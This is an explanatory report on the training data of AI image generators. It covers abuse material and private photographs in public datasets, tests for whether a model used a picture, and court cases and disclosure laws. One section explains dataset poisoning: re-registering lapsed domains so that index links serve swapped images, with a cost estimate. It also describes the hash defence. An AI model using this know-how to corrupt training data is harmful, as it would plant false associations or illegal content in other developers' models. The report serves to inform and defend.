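No organisation keeps a hash list of ordinary private photographs, so a developer can't remove them in the same way. In June and July 2024, the campaign group Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children and 190 of Australian children in LAION-5B, after reviewing less than 0.0001 percent of the dataset. Some of the captions or web addresses included the children's names. LAION says that the group sent it 399 links, only some of which contained private information. It removed them all.

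The most thorough audit of personal data concerns CommonPool, an index of 12.8 billion image-text pairs that the DataComp project published in 2023. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1 percent of it in April 2025. Software extracted text from the images and flagged possible names, account numbers and identity documents. The researchers then checked flagged items by hand because the software often mistook random digits for identity or account numbers.

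A sample of CommonPool contained credit cards, passports, driving licences, social security numbers and birth certificates, including some that belonged to children. Each confirmed example represents roughly a thousand in the full dataset. The sample had 22 entries that gave a person's name and sexual orientation, which suggests about 22,000 overall, or between 14,000 and 33,000 allowing for sampling error. The researchers also estimate that CommonPool includes at least 136,000 résumés of people with a public online presence. These figures are minimums, because the team worked mainly in English and its software missed some kinds of information.

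CommonPool's developers tried to protect people by making the download program blur every face that a detection tool had marked, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the tool missed at least 100 million. Users can also switch the blurring off and use the published markings to find the faces.

The developers warned that the dataset probably contained sensitive data. They intended it for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use. According to Hong and colleagues, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times.

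### Harm that outlasts a withdrawal

Hong and colleagues argue that information can be public and still be hard to find, an idea called practical obscurity. This is their reply to people who defend these datasets, who often point out that the pictures were already public. A photograph on a forgotten family blog has a few visitors, but once it is in an index, anyone can search for it by its caption, alongside billions of others. The person who put it online may also have meant it for one audience, such as the readers of a school newsletter, and never agreed to anything else.

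Publishing a dataset's index can help people discover that it includes their pictures without giving them a way to get those pictures removed. Somebody who found their own medical records through LAION-5B asked for their removal. A member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, since LAION hosted none of them. The public search page that made such discoveries possible is now offline, so ordinary people have lost an easy way to check for their own pictures. Its code is still available, and a stranger with the skill to run it and an old copy of the dataset can still search it.

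Withdrawing a dataset doesn't remove those copies. 404 Media found many still in circulation in December 2023. CommonPool also overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both come from Common Crawl. An existing index also doesn't change when a website owner later decides to opt out. CommonPool uses web snapshots from 2014 to 2022, before many sites began to tell AI crawlers to stay away, and its download program didn't check for such site-wide instructions when Hong and colleagues examined it.

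Models already trained on the data don't change when somebody cleans the dataset. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm was in the models, and that probably thousands were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. His report recommended that people stop distributing those without safety measures. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, as PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes, but it couldn't delete other people's copies. (Stability AI replied to the report that Runway, not Stability, had released version 1.5, and that Stability had trained its own models on a filtered part of LAION-5B.)

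It is uncertain how much the illegal pictures affected the models, since a generator can also produce abuse images by combining what it learned from legal ones. According to Thiel's report, the illegal pictures probably had some influence of their own, and the greatest concern is repeated pictures of the same victim. Nearly 30 percent of the English part of LAION-5B consists of duplicates, according to earlier research cited in *Into the LAIONs Den*.

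### Dataset poisoning

An index dataset also has a security weakness because it fixes each picture's address but not the content at that address. When a website's domain registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and put different pictures at the listed addresses. Teams that download the dataset afterwards get the new pictures with the old captions. In this kind of attack, called dataset poisoning, an attacker could teach models a false association, such as between a company's logo and a rival's name, or plant illegal images in many datasets at once.

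Poisoning a web-scale dataset used to be cheap. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that in 2022, $60 would have been enough to control 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000.

The known defence is to publish a cryptographic hash with each link, so that the download program can discard any picture that has changed. LAION calculated hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023 in response to this research, and later used the same hashes to search for CSAM. The hashes can't reveal pictures that somebody swapped before LAION calculated them. A strict check also discards pictures with harmless changes, such as those a website has compressed again to save space, so the dataset shrinks faster.

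A developer that keeps its list of training images secret gives attackers fewer known targets. It can still be attacked, since it may have downloaded pictures from a public index, and an attacker can guess which popular sites it crawls.

### What closed developers have reported

A secret dataset can't lead strangers to illegal images, but it can still contain them, and outsiders learn about this mainly when the developer reports the images to NCMEC. American law requires companies to report CSAM they become aware of, but not to search for it or explain where they found it.

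In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports connected with AI, including 380,000 from Amazon. Many people assumed that these were reports of AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* attributes this partly to NCMEC's reporting form, which had one box for "Generative AI" whether a company had found a generated image or a real one in its training data, so the totals don't show how many reports were of each kind.

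In January 2026, a Bloomberg investigation, republished by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), reported that Amazon had been scanning training data from outside sources, mostly the public web, for known child sexual abuse material. Amazon removed the matches before training and reported them automatically. None of the matches were AI-generated, and Amazon acknowledged that it had set a low bar for a match, so many were false.

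Amazon (2026) gave the final count in an April letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. It had reported 1,098,047 possible instances in 2025. After people reviewed them, it confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 99.6 percent.

A small error rate can produce that many false alarms when a company scans enough material. Amazon says it scanned "billions" of items. If it scanned 5 billion, the software wrongly flagged only about 0.02 percent of them, but the false alarms outnumbered the real cases by 250 to one.

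Amazon's data may have been no cleaner than LAION's. Amazon would have found 0.9 confirmed instances per million items if it scanned 5 billion, or 0.4 if it scanned 11 billion. LAION-5B had 0.4 matches per million, many of them unconfirmed. The comparison is rough, since Amazon's total includes videos and the two organisations may have used different hash lists. LAION had also filtered its data before release. More importantly, Amazon checked its data against lists of known CSAM before training, while LAION didn't do so before publishing.

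### Whether anyone could trace the source

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC told the committee that none of Amazon's 1.1 million reports initially contained information that police could act on. The document quotes an Amazon representative as saying that the company's systems "were intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user behind it. Amazon said in its defence that it had warned NCMEC about this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

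In January 2026, Amazon still said it didn't have the necessary data. By April, it had given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed images "where available", so at least some of the sources were traceable. It hasn't published how many of the images had an address. By August, it had people check each match from the public web before reporting it, and its reports included source addresses and file names, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

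This delay mattered because NCMEC needs a picture's web address to get it taken down. Websites that NCMEC notified in 2025 took an average of 2.6 days to remove the content. NCMEC couldn't notify anyone about the material Amazon found because it didn't have the addresses. Every entry in LAION-5B included a web address, so Stanford could pass on the sources with its results.

The other companies that Bloomberg asked said less about what they had found.

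| Company | Scans its training data for CSAM | Has it found any? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | 4,376 confirmed instances in 2025 |
| Google | Yes | Has reported suspected CSAM; gave no figure |
| OpenAI | Yes | Has reported suspected CSAM; gave no figure |
| Meta | Yes | Didn't comment |
| Anthropic | Yes | Has reported none from its training data |

An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon had made only "a handful" of such reports, and that these had enough detail for police to act on. Two months later, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counted more than 12,000 training-data reports, excluding Amazon's. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and NCMEC's summary doesn't name the companies or give the number of reports NCMEC confirmed. The figures also cover AI models of all kinds, so they can't show what any particular image generator was trained on.

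### Alternatives to full publication

Some ways of handling a dataset keep much of the benefit of openness while doing less harm. The judgments in this table are estimates.

| Design | Known CSAM | CSAM that is on no list | Private photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against hash lists before training or release | Removes most of it | Misses it | Misses them |
| Remove all explicit images, or all children | Removes much of it | Removes much of it | Removes some |
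| Give vetted auditors access | They can verify the cleaning | They can search with classifiers | They can estimate how many there are |
| Publish an index with hashes | Anyone with a hash list can check | Specialists can search, but so can offenders | Exposes them |

The first design is the easiest to defend. Thiel thinks LAION could have removed all the known CSAM if it had worked with a child-safety organisation while building the dataset. Lloyd Richardson, director of technology at C3P, calls the presence of known abuse images in research datasets "largely preventable". Developers need to repeat the check because the lists of known images keep growing. Thiel believes this is one reason Stanford found abuse images on large social networks, which often scan a picture only when someone uploads it.

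Removing whole categories of pictures also catches ones that nobody has listed, though automated filters still miss some pictures of children. Removing private photographs this way would mean removing nearly all pictures of people, since a filter cannot easily distinguish a passport photograph from a celebrity portrait.

LAION's sign-up form for Re-LAION-5B makes casual misuse less likely, but it is much weaker than vetting, and anyone who downloads the dataset can still pass it on. An auditor who works on the developer's own computers doesn't need to take a copy away.

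Few people can lawfully view the suspected images in such an audit. The Internet Watch Foundation works under an agreement with British prosecutors. Two researchers at Purdue University in Indiana have police status for this purpose and view material only in a secure law enforcement building. Stanford's study shows that other researchers can do the rest of the audit by submitting web addresses for matching and leaving the viewing to C3P.

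Vetted access would also spread scrutiny more fairly, since developers who publish their data now attract nearly all of it. Hong and colleagues worry that their own audit could encourage secrecy for this reason. Thiel, who criticised LAION's release as careless, argues that closed companies' datasets should be open to similar audits. He suspects that these datasets have the same problems to varying degrees.

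Companies could publish the results of such an audit without publishing any links. A useful report would give the number of items scanned, the hash lists used, the numbers of matches and confirmed cases, and the share with a known source. Amazon has published the numbers of matches and confirmed cases, but it gives the number of items scanned only as "billions", so outsiders can't calculate how common the material was.

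## Can outsiders find out what a model was trained on?

Publishing training data would matter less if outsiders could find out what a developer had used. They have tried to do so by searching public datasets, testing finished models, reporting what insiders know and demanding records in court. Of these methods, only a lawsuit has led to a court order requiring a secretive developer of image generators to hand over a full copy of its data, and that copy goes to the other side's lawyers and experts.

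### Searching published datasets

Have I Been Trained, a website from Spawning AI, lets people search LAION-5B. Government Technology's *Have your photos been used to train an AI?* explains that users type in a name or upload a photograph, and the site shows the closest matches. Sarah Andersen searched the site for her drawings before a court first allowed her lawsuit against Stability AI to proceed.

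Searches of LAION's data have unexpectedly turned up patients' medical photographs. In September 2022, a woman who posts online as Lapine found a photograph of her face that a doctor had taken in 2013. According to The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable*, she had agreed to its use only in her medical file. The doctor died in 2018, and Lapine doesn't know how the picture reached the web. Reporters at Ars Technica then found thousands of similar patient photographs.

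A match proves that the dataset lists a picture, but not that a particular model learned from it. Even for the early versions of Stable Diffusion, published figures put the training set at 160 million, about 600 million or 2 billion images, probably because they count different stages of training. LAION-5B has 5.85 billion entries, so most of them were not used in at least some of those stages.

Finding no match is even less informative. *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025) used recent uploads as its examples of pictures no model had seen, and checked with Have I Been Trained that they were absent from "any known training corpus". But the site can't search what Midjourney, OpenAI or Alibaba collected privately. It also depends on volunteers or a small company to maintain it. The latest update in datalicenses.pages.dev's *Spawning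 Do Not Train Registry* is from September 2025.

### Getting a training picture back out of the model

Sometimes a model has memorised a picture so closely that it can reproduce it. The best-known demonstration is from Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, who tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 as follows:

1. They found the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates and took their captions.
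2. They generated 500 pictures from each caption, each from different random noise, for a total of 175 million.
3. They looked for captions that kept producing the same picture. To compare two pictures, they cut each into 16 tiles and used the pair of tiles that differed most, since comparing whole pictures made any two with a grey background look alike. They flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical.
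4. They compared the flagged pictures with the original training images.

They measured the distance between a generated picture $a$ and a training image $b$ as

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the brightness values of the two pictures on a scale from 0 to 1, and $d$ is how many values each picture has. They counted a picture as extracted if the distance was at most 0.15. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

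This produced 94 training images. The researchers recognised another 13 near-copies by eye and reported a total of 109, although the two numbers add up to 107 and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Of the extracted images, 58 percent were photographs of a recognisable person. The team also tested Google's Imagen, which was then closed to the public, and extracted 23 of the 1,000 images with the most duplicates.

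A near-exact copy of a detailed photograph is strong evidence that the model was trained on that photograph, because it would otherwise be extremely unlikely to produce the copy. Matches with simple pictures are weaker evidence. In a smaller experiment, Nasr and colleagues found that nearly all the generated pictures closest to a training image were blue skies or green landscapes. A copy also doesn't show which website the developer downloaded the picture from.

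The main weakness of this method is that it rarely works. About one in 3,200 of the captions produced a memorised image, even though the researchers had picked the ones most likely to work. When they tried the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training set, they extracted none. Extracting images from newer models is even harder. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) notes that exact copying is much rarer in models whose developers first removed duplicates from the data. An illustrator who fails to extract a drawing therefore learns almost nothing about whether the developer used it.

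A photographer could try this on a closed service, since generating pictures doesn't require the weights and the photographer already has the original to compare them with. But the caption used in training may be synthetic and available only to the developer.

### Membership tests

A membership test is meant to determine whether a picture was in the training set, even if the model can't reproduce it. The simplest kind measures the loss, which is the model's error in predicting noise added to the picture, and treats an unusually small loss as a sign that the model was trained on that picture. But a good model also predicts the noise well for pictures it wasn't trained on.

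Recent tests get better results by changing the caption. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) reword a picture's caption in several ways and check how closely the generated pictures still resemble the original. They expect rewording to reduce the resemblance less if the model was trained on that picture and caption. Their test, SD-MIA, works on closed services because it needs only the generated pictures.

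Sony and the Korean university KAIST developed another test, LoFIT, which Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026) describe in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*. It adds noise to a picture and compares the model's prediction under the original caption with its prediction under a different one. The tester then calculates

$$v=\frac{\langle r,\delta\rangle}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}$$

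Here $r$ is the error of the prediction under the original caption, and $\delta$ is the change in the prediction when the caption changes. The angle brackets mean multiplying $r$ and $\delta$ entry by entry and adding up the results, and the denominator is the size of the change. A negative $v$ means that a small step towards the other caption's prediction would reduce the error. Training should already have removed most such improvements for the pictures it used, so a high average $v$ over many captions and noise samples suggests that the picture was in the training data. The test needs the model's predictions during denoising, which outsiders can get from downloaded weights but not from ChatGPT.

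The next table shows the share of training pictures that each test found. The researchers set each test to wrongly flag 5 percent of other pictures, or 1 percent in the last row. Random guessing would find 5 percent of the training pictures, or 1 percent in the last row.

| Test | Model | False alarms | Training pictures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loss | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5% | 7.2% |
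| LoFIT | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5% | 10.1% |
| SD-MIA, run by Cha and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5% | 11.2% |
| SD-MIA, run by Qi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5% | 13.7% |
| SD-MIA, run by Qi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 5% | 18.3% |
| LoFIT | Stable Diffusion XL after further training on captioned Flickr photographs | 1% | 71.9% |

The last row is so much better because LoFIT trained the model further on a small set of pictures and tested it on those. The original training uses most pictures only once or a few times, which leaves a much fainter trace. Artists therefore have a better chance of showing that somebody built a style add-on from a few dozen of their drawings than that the underlying model was trained on their work.

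Many early tests of whether a picture was in a model's training data seemed to work well because of flaws in how they were set up. Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, found that researchers had often used models trained hundreds of times on the same few pictures. Others had taken the training pictures from one collection and the comparison pictures from another. In two such set-ups, a simple program could pick out 88 to 95 percent of the training pictures without using the model, because the collections looked different. The tests run in these set-ups may therefore only have been telling the collections apart.

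The result for Stable Diffusion 3.5 has a related problem, because Stability AI hasn't said that it trained this version on LAION's data. Qi and colleagues had to assume it did. They took their supposed training pictures from LAION and their comparison pictures from Flickr uploads since January 2025. They made the same assumption about DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. They matched the two sets of pictures for content, and a program could barely tell them apart, so the test seems to be detecting something real, but nobody outside the companies can check how often it was right.

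### Why a positive test may prove little

Suppose an illustrator has 1,000 drawings online and a developer trained a model on 100 of them. A test as good as SD-MIA is on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would flag about 14 of those 100, along with 45 of the 900 that the developer never used, so about three quarters of the flagged drawings would be false positives.

In general, if a developer used a share $\pi$ of the pictures under suspicion, and the test flags a share $t$ of the used pictures and a share $f$ of the others, the probability that the developer used a flagged picture is

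$$P(\text{used}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

The next table applies this formula to three of the results above.

| Test | Half of the pictures used | 10% used | 1% used |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoFIT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 67% | 18% | 2% |
| SD-MIA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Qi and colleagues) | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| LoFIT on Stable Diffusion XL after further training | 99% | 89% | 42% |

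A negative result is even weaker evidence. If half of the pictures were used for training, a negative result from SD-MIA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 lowers the probability that a given picture was among them from 50 to only 48 percent.

*On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) warned that most candidates in practice are not training data, so false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that can be added to existing tests to limit the expected share of false results among the positives. This makes the positives more trustworthy, but probably leaves few of them if the existing test is weak.

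These calculations also assume that the tester knows the false-alarm rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can know it for a large closed model. To learn how the model would have behaved without the picture, the tester would have to retrain it on data that only the developer has. Testing the model on pictures made after it was trained doesn't solve this, because newer pictures differ from older ones in other ways.

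In an experiment described in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022), tests also often flagged pictures that merely resembled a training picture. The researchers imagine an auditor who presents a positive test in court, and an accused company that responds by showing that the test also flags similar data the model wasn't trained on. A photographer who took 20 nearly identical frames of a wedding couldn't rely on such a test to show which frame the developer had copied.

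### Testing a whole collection

A single picture gives weak evidence, but testing many together can give stronger evidence. Suppose a photographer tests 1,000 pictures that a developer used for training. SD-MIA should flag about 137 of them, compared with about 50 if the developer had used none. Chance would almost never produce such a difference if the errors are independent. In tests on sets of 30 pictures, Qi and colleagues scored above 95 percent at telling training sets from other sets, on a measure where guessing scores 50.

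This still depends on the false-alarm rate. If this photographer's kind of picture is easy for the model, and the test wrongly flags 13.7 percent of such pictures instead of 5 percent, then 137 positives would be expected even if the developer had used none of the photographer's pictures. A larger collection makes the measured rate more precise but doesn't correct that error.

Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, try to get around the problem by making their own comparison pictures. Another kind of image generator redraws each of the photographer's pictures to create similar ones that the suspected model can't have trained on. The originals also go through that generator's image compressor, so both sets have the same technical flaws. A program then estimates what share of the originals behaves differently from the redrawn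 versions.

The researchers' estimate was off by less than 10 percentage points on average for most of the five models they tested. Checking 1,000 pictures against one model took about 42 minutes on a single Nvidia A100 chip, so cost is no obstacle. But all five models were trained on ImageNet and generated pictures by category instead of from written descriptions. The researchers also left out the case an innocent developer would care about most, in which none of the pictures were used for training. Other methods are supposed to handle that case.

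Łapacz and colleagues chose models with public data because they needed to know what the models had been trained on. Researchers can measure a test's accuracy only on models whose training data has been disclosed, so tests meant for secretive developers' models depend on other developers being open.

Owners can get sounder evidence if they prepare before publishing. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random mark, which they call a canary. A photographer might choose one of 10,000 faint patterns at random and add it to every picture. Later, the photographer checks which of the 10,000 the model responds to as most familiar. If the model never saw the pictures, the chance that the chosen pattern ranks among the top $k$ of $N$ possibilities is at most

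$$\frac{k}{N}$$

so a first place would happen by luck at most once in 10,000 times. The photographer doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data. However, this can't help with pictures that are already online, and a developer's resizing or compression might erase the pattern.

### What reporters learned about Adobe Firefly

Journalists can sometimes get answers from people inside a company. For example, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the training data for Firefly, which Adobe had promoted as a "commercially safe" alternative to Midjourney, included AI-generated pictures. The Star's republished version, *Adobe's 'ethical' Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images* (2024), shows how the reporters found out.

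Bloomberg's evidence came from Adobe staff. In Discord chat groups that Adobe runs for its contributors, one employee wrote in June 2023 that the finished version of Firefly would leave out AI-generated content. In September, another wrote that Adobe had decided to include it because it "enhances our dataset training model". Several unnamed employees told Bloomberg that staff had disagreed from the start about using AI-generated content.

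Some contributors had already found out because Adobe paid a bonus to people whose pictures it had used in training. One of them, Brian Penny, had submitted thousands of AI-generated pictures, mostly from Midjourney. He was surprised to get the money and said that Adobe should be more open about its training.

Adobe replied that the AI-generated share was only about 5 percent. It also said that its moderators check every picture submitted to Adobe Stock for trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names. A social media post quoted by Creative Bloq, however, claims that many of the AI-generated pictures have artists' names in their metadata, including the names of some of the artists suing Stability AI.

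The report corrected a misleading impression that customers could hardly have corrected themselves. But the 5 percent figure is Adobe's own, and reporters could not check it. They also depended on staff willing to talk and on messages Adobe had posted to thousands of outsiders. Reporting of this kind can expose a company's policy, but a photographer can seldom use it to find out whether a particular picture was in the data.

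### The order against Midjourney

A US court can make a developer open its records during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence to the other. The most far-reaching example for image generators is the order of 29 September 2026 in the case that Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios brought against Midjourney. Both sides had agreed on its terms. According to PayAuthors, Midjourney must:

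- identify every place where it stores the images and videos that it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model;
- transfer a complete copy, including captions, metadata and any numerical summaries of the pictures that it kept, to online storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control;
- provide a manifest, which is a list of what it has handed over;
- provide a sworn declaration that it left nothing out, from a named person whom the studios' lawyers can question under oath.

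No outside test provides evidence nearly as strong as this, because the studios' experts can search the pictures themselves and lying in the declaration would be a crime. But if Midjourney deleted some of its older data before the lawsuit, the experts can't recover it from a copy of what remains.

Discovery is also slow and expensive. The studios sued in June 2025, 15 months before the order, and they must share the cost of transferring and storing the data. Almost three years after suing, the artists in Andersen's case were still asking a judge to make Midjourney describe more fully how it trains its models. *Discovery Dispute Midjourney filtering of data* (2025), the letter in which both sides put their arguments to the judge, describes them as "at impasse". Midjourney's admission that it had used web addresses from LAION's datasets is dated 13 March 2026, the day given in the letter as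 the expected end of fact-gathering.

Companies that sue may also have to answer questions about their own AI training. Midjourney defends its training as fair use and has asked whether the studios suing it also train AI on other people's work. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that a judge refused this request in June 2026 and that Midjourney asked for a review.

Claimants usually need a plausible case before they can get discovery. The studios built theirs on Midjourney's pictures of their characters. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) describes this focus on outputs as a new approach. Andersen had needed a public dataset to build a case. Discovery is therefore hardest to get for the people who start with the least information.

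The public may still learn some of what the studios find if it comes up at trial or in published court papers. But the order gives other artists no right to search the copy for their own pictures.

### When a claimant has no evidence

*Like Company v Google*, a European case about text, shows what can happen when a claimant can't show that a developer trained on its work. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduces their content. A Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training involves copying and, if so, whether the exception for text and data mining permits it.

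On 3 November 2026, the Court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, recommended leaving both questions unanswered. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he calls them hypothetical, partly because "nothing supports the assumption" that Google used the publisher's articles for training. His other reason is that the publisher's right covers "online use" of a press publication, and training isn't such a use, so better evidence of training might not have been enough.

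He treats the questions about the chatbot's answers differently. People can see those answers, and he accepts that the chatbot presumably drew on the articles to write them. The claimant is therefore in much the same position as the studios, whose best evidence was also what the product showed its users.

The opinion doesn't bind the judges, and Szpunar gives provisional views on training anyway, including that it involves copying. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) notes that two more Hungarian cases about generative AI and copyright are pending before the same court. But the opinion shows how secrecy can leave a legal question unsettled, since a court may decline to rule on copying that nobody can show happened.

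### Presuming that the developer used the work

One proposed solution is to make the developer prove that it didn't use a work. The French Senate unanimously passed a bill to this effect on 8 April 2026, according to La Semaine Juridique's *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026). It would apply to all kinds of AI models. Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d’auteur* (2026), an AI-written news summary, describes how it would work. In a civil lawsuit, the claimant would need to show some sign from the model's development, deployment or output that made the use plausible. The court would then presume that the developer had used the work unless the developer proved otherwise.

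Supporters of the bill argue that copyright is of little use if nobody can prove an infringement. La Semaine Juridique, a French law journal, says that secrecy about training data takes away people's right to go to court. An open letter published by Procirep, which represents French film and television producers, calls the bill a modest change that applies only where there are "serious indications" of use.

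Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece opposing the bill, argues that a company can't prove a negative, that lawsuits would multiply and that French AI companies would suffer. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, opposes the bill on grounds of competitiveness and defence, and prefers a tax. Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026) notes that technology companies have also warned, without giving examples, that some models might leave France.

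The objection about proving a negative is only partly convincing for images. A developer that kept its training pictures, or a perceptual hash of each one, could search them for a disputed photograph and show the result to a court in confidence. A list of web addresses would help less, because the same photograph may appear on many sites. A developer that kept no records could not clear itself, even if it was innocent. The bill would therefore give new projects a strong reason to keep good records but could be unfair to older ones.

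Much would depend on what counts as a plausible sign. If 10 percent of an illustrator's drawings were in the training data, a positive result from SD-MIA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would still be wrong about three times out of four. A generated picture in the illustrator's style isn't conclusive either, since the model might have learned the style from imitators. If courts accepted such signs too easily, developers would have to defend themselves against many mistaken claims. A near-exact copy of a detailed drawing would be a much better reason to shift the burden of proof.

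In *Amendement N° AC9*, Bothorel (2026) proposed exempting developers that meet the transparency duties in Article 53 of the EU AI Act. This would have rewarded disclosure, but a developer can meet those duties without saying whether it used a particular picture. A National Assembly committee rejected the amendment. On 18 November the committee adopted a compromise amendment to the bill, according to Burnod (2026) in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*. The full Assembly was due to debate the bill the next day but ran out of time, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026), so the bill isn't law.

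Even if it passes, a presumption of use would settle only whether a developer used a work, not where it did so, which was Getty's difficulty in London. Szpunar likewise treats as a separate question whether EU copyright law can protect works against training outside the EU.

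## Do legally required summaries tell people what they need?

Laws can also require developers to describe their training data publicly before anyone sues. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content from every developer that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market. California's AB 2013 requires similar documentation from developers whose generative AI systems are available to Californians. Neither law exempts open-weight models. Midjourney and Black Forest Labs have published documents under both laws.

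The EU summary is meant to help people with "legitimate interests", including copyright owners, exercise and enforce their rights. One way to judge it is by how much a photographer could learn from it about whether a developer trained on her pictures.

### The EU template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form developers must fill in, with instructions.

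| Part of the form | What the developer must give | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | For images, one of three bands: under 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, or over 1 billion | The exact number and each source's share |
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" dataset and a link to it | The names of smaller ones |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, video or audio | The suppliers |
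| Other private data | The names of the main datasets that are already publicly known, and a general description of the rest | All other names |
| Crawled websites | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the months of collection, the kinds of site, and the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content | The other 90 percent, and all individual pages and pictures |
| User data | Which of its services the data came from | The amount |
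| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it | Captions that AI models wrote for existing pictures |

Developers must also describe how they respect opt-outs and remove illegal content.

The size bands are very wide. The ImageNet model's 1.2 million pictures and MONET's 103.8 million would fall into the same one.

A public dataset counts as large if, after filtering, it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its type that the developer used. Licensed pictures don't count towards that total, so a developer can't push LAION-5B below the threshold by licensing more pictures. The exclusion of captions is a bigger gap for image generators, because a developer can have another company's model rewrite every caption in its dataset without naming that model.

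The list of websites could be the most useful part, since the Commission wants full names such as "example.com". A large company that crawled 20 million domains would have to list 2 million. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer, so for the same crawl they would list only 1,000. A photographer's portfolio site might well be among the 2 million but would rarely be among the 1,000. A full list could help a claimant like the Hungarian publisher Like Company, which, as Szpunar noted, had no evidence that Google trained on its articles. It would have been less useful to EVOX, whose photographs were all on other companies' websites.

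For websites below the cut-off, the Commission recommends that developers tell copyright owners on request whether they scraped a particular domain and trained on its content. This disclosure comes closest to what the photographer needs, but it is voluntary.

The Commission left these gaps deliberately. The Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed", and the Commission chose to protect the exact mixture of sources, the detail most easily justified as a trade secret. It says the template requires little information about licensed data because the copyright owners are parties to the licences. That is a good reason if a photographer signed the licence herself, but her agency may have signed it without telling her. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) criticises the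 template as too weak, as do media and creative groups.

Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to publish the summary for a new model by the time they release it in Europe. For older models, they have until 2 August 2027 and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too hard to recover. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Midjourney, 3 percent of its reported 2025 revenue would be about $15 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million.

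The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether the developer used a particular work.

### California's AB 2013

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The state has no official form for the required summaries. The online newsletter article *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the law's 12 topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection and first use, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

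| | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | New ones since August 2025; older ones by August 2027 | Released or substantially updated since 1 January 2022 |
| Format | Official template | The developer's own |
| Websites | Top 10 percent by amount of content | No specific question |
| Copyright | How the developer respects opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected material |
| Personal information | Part of some general descriptions | Whether the data includes any |
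| Penalty | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | None in the law itself |

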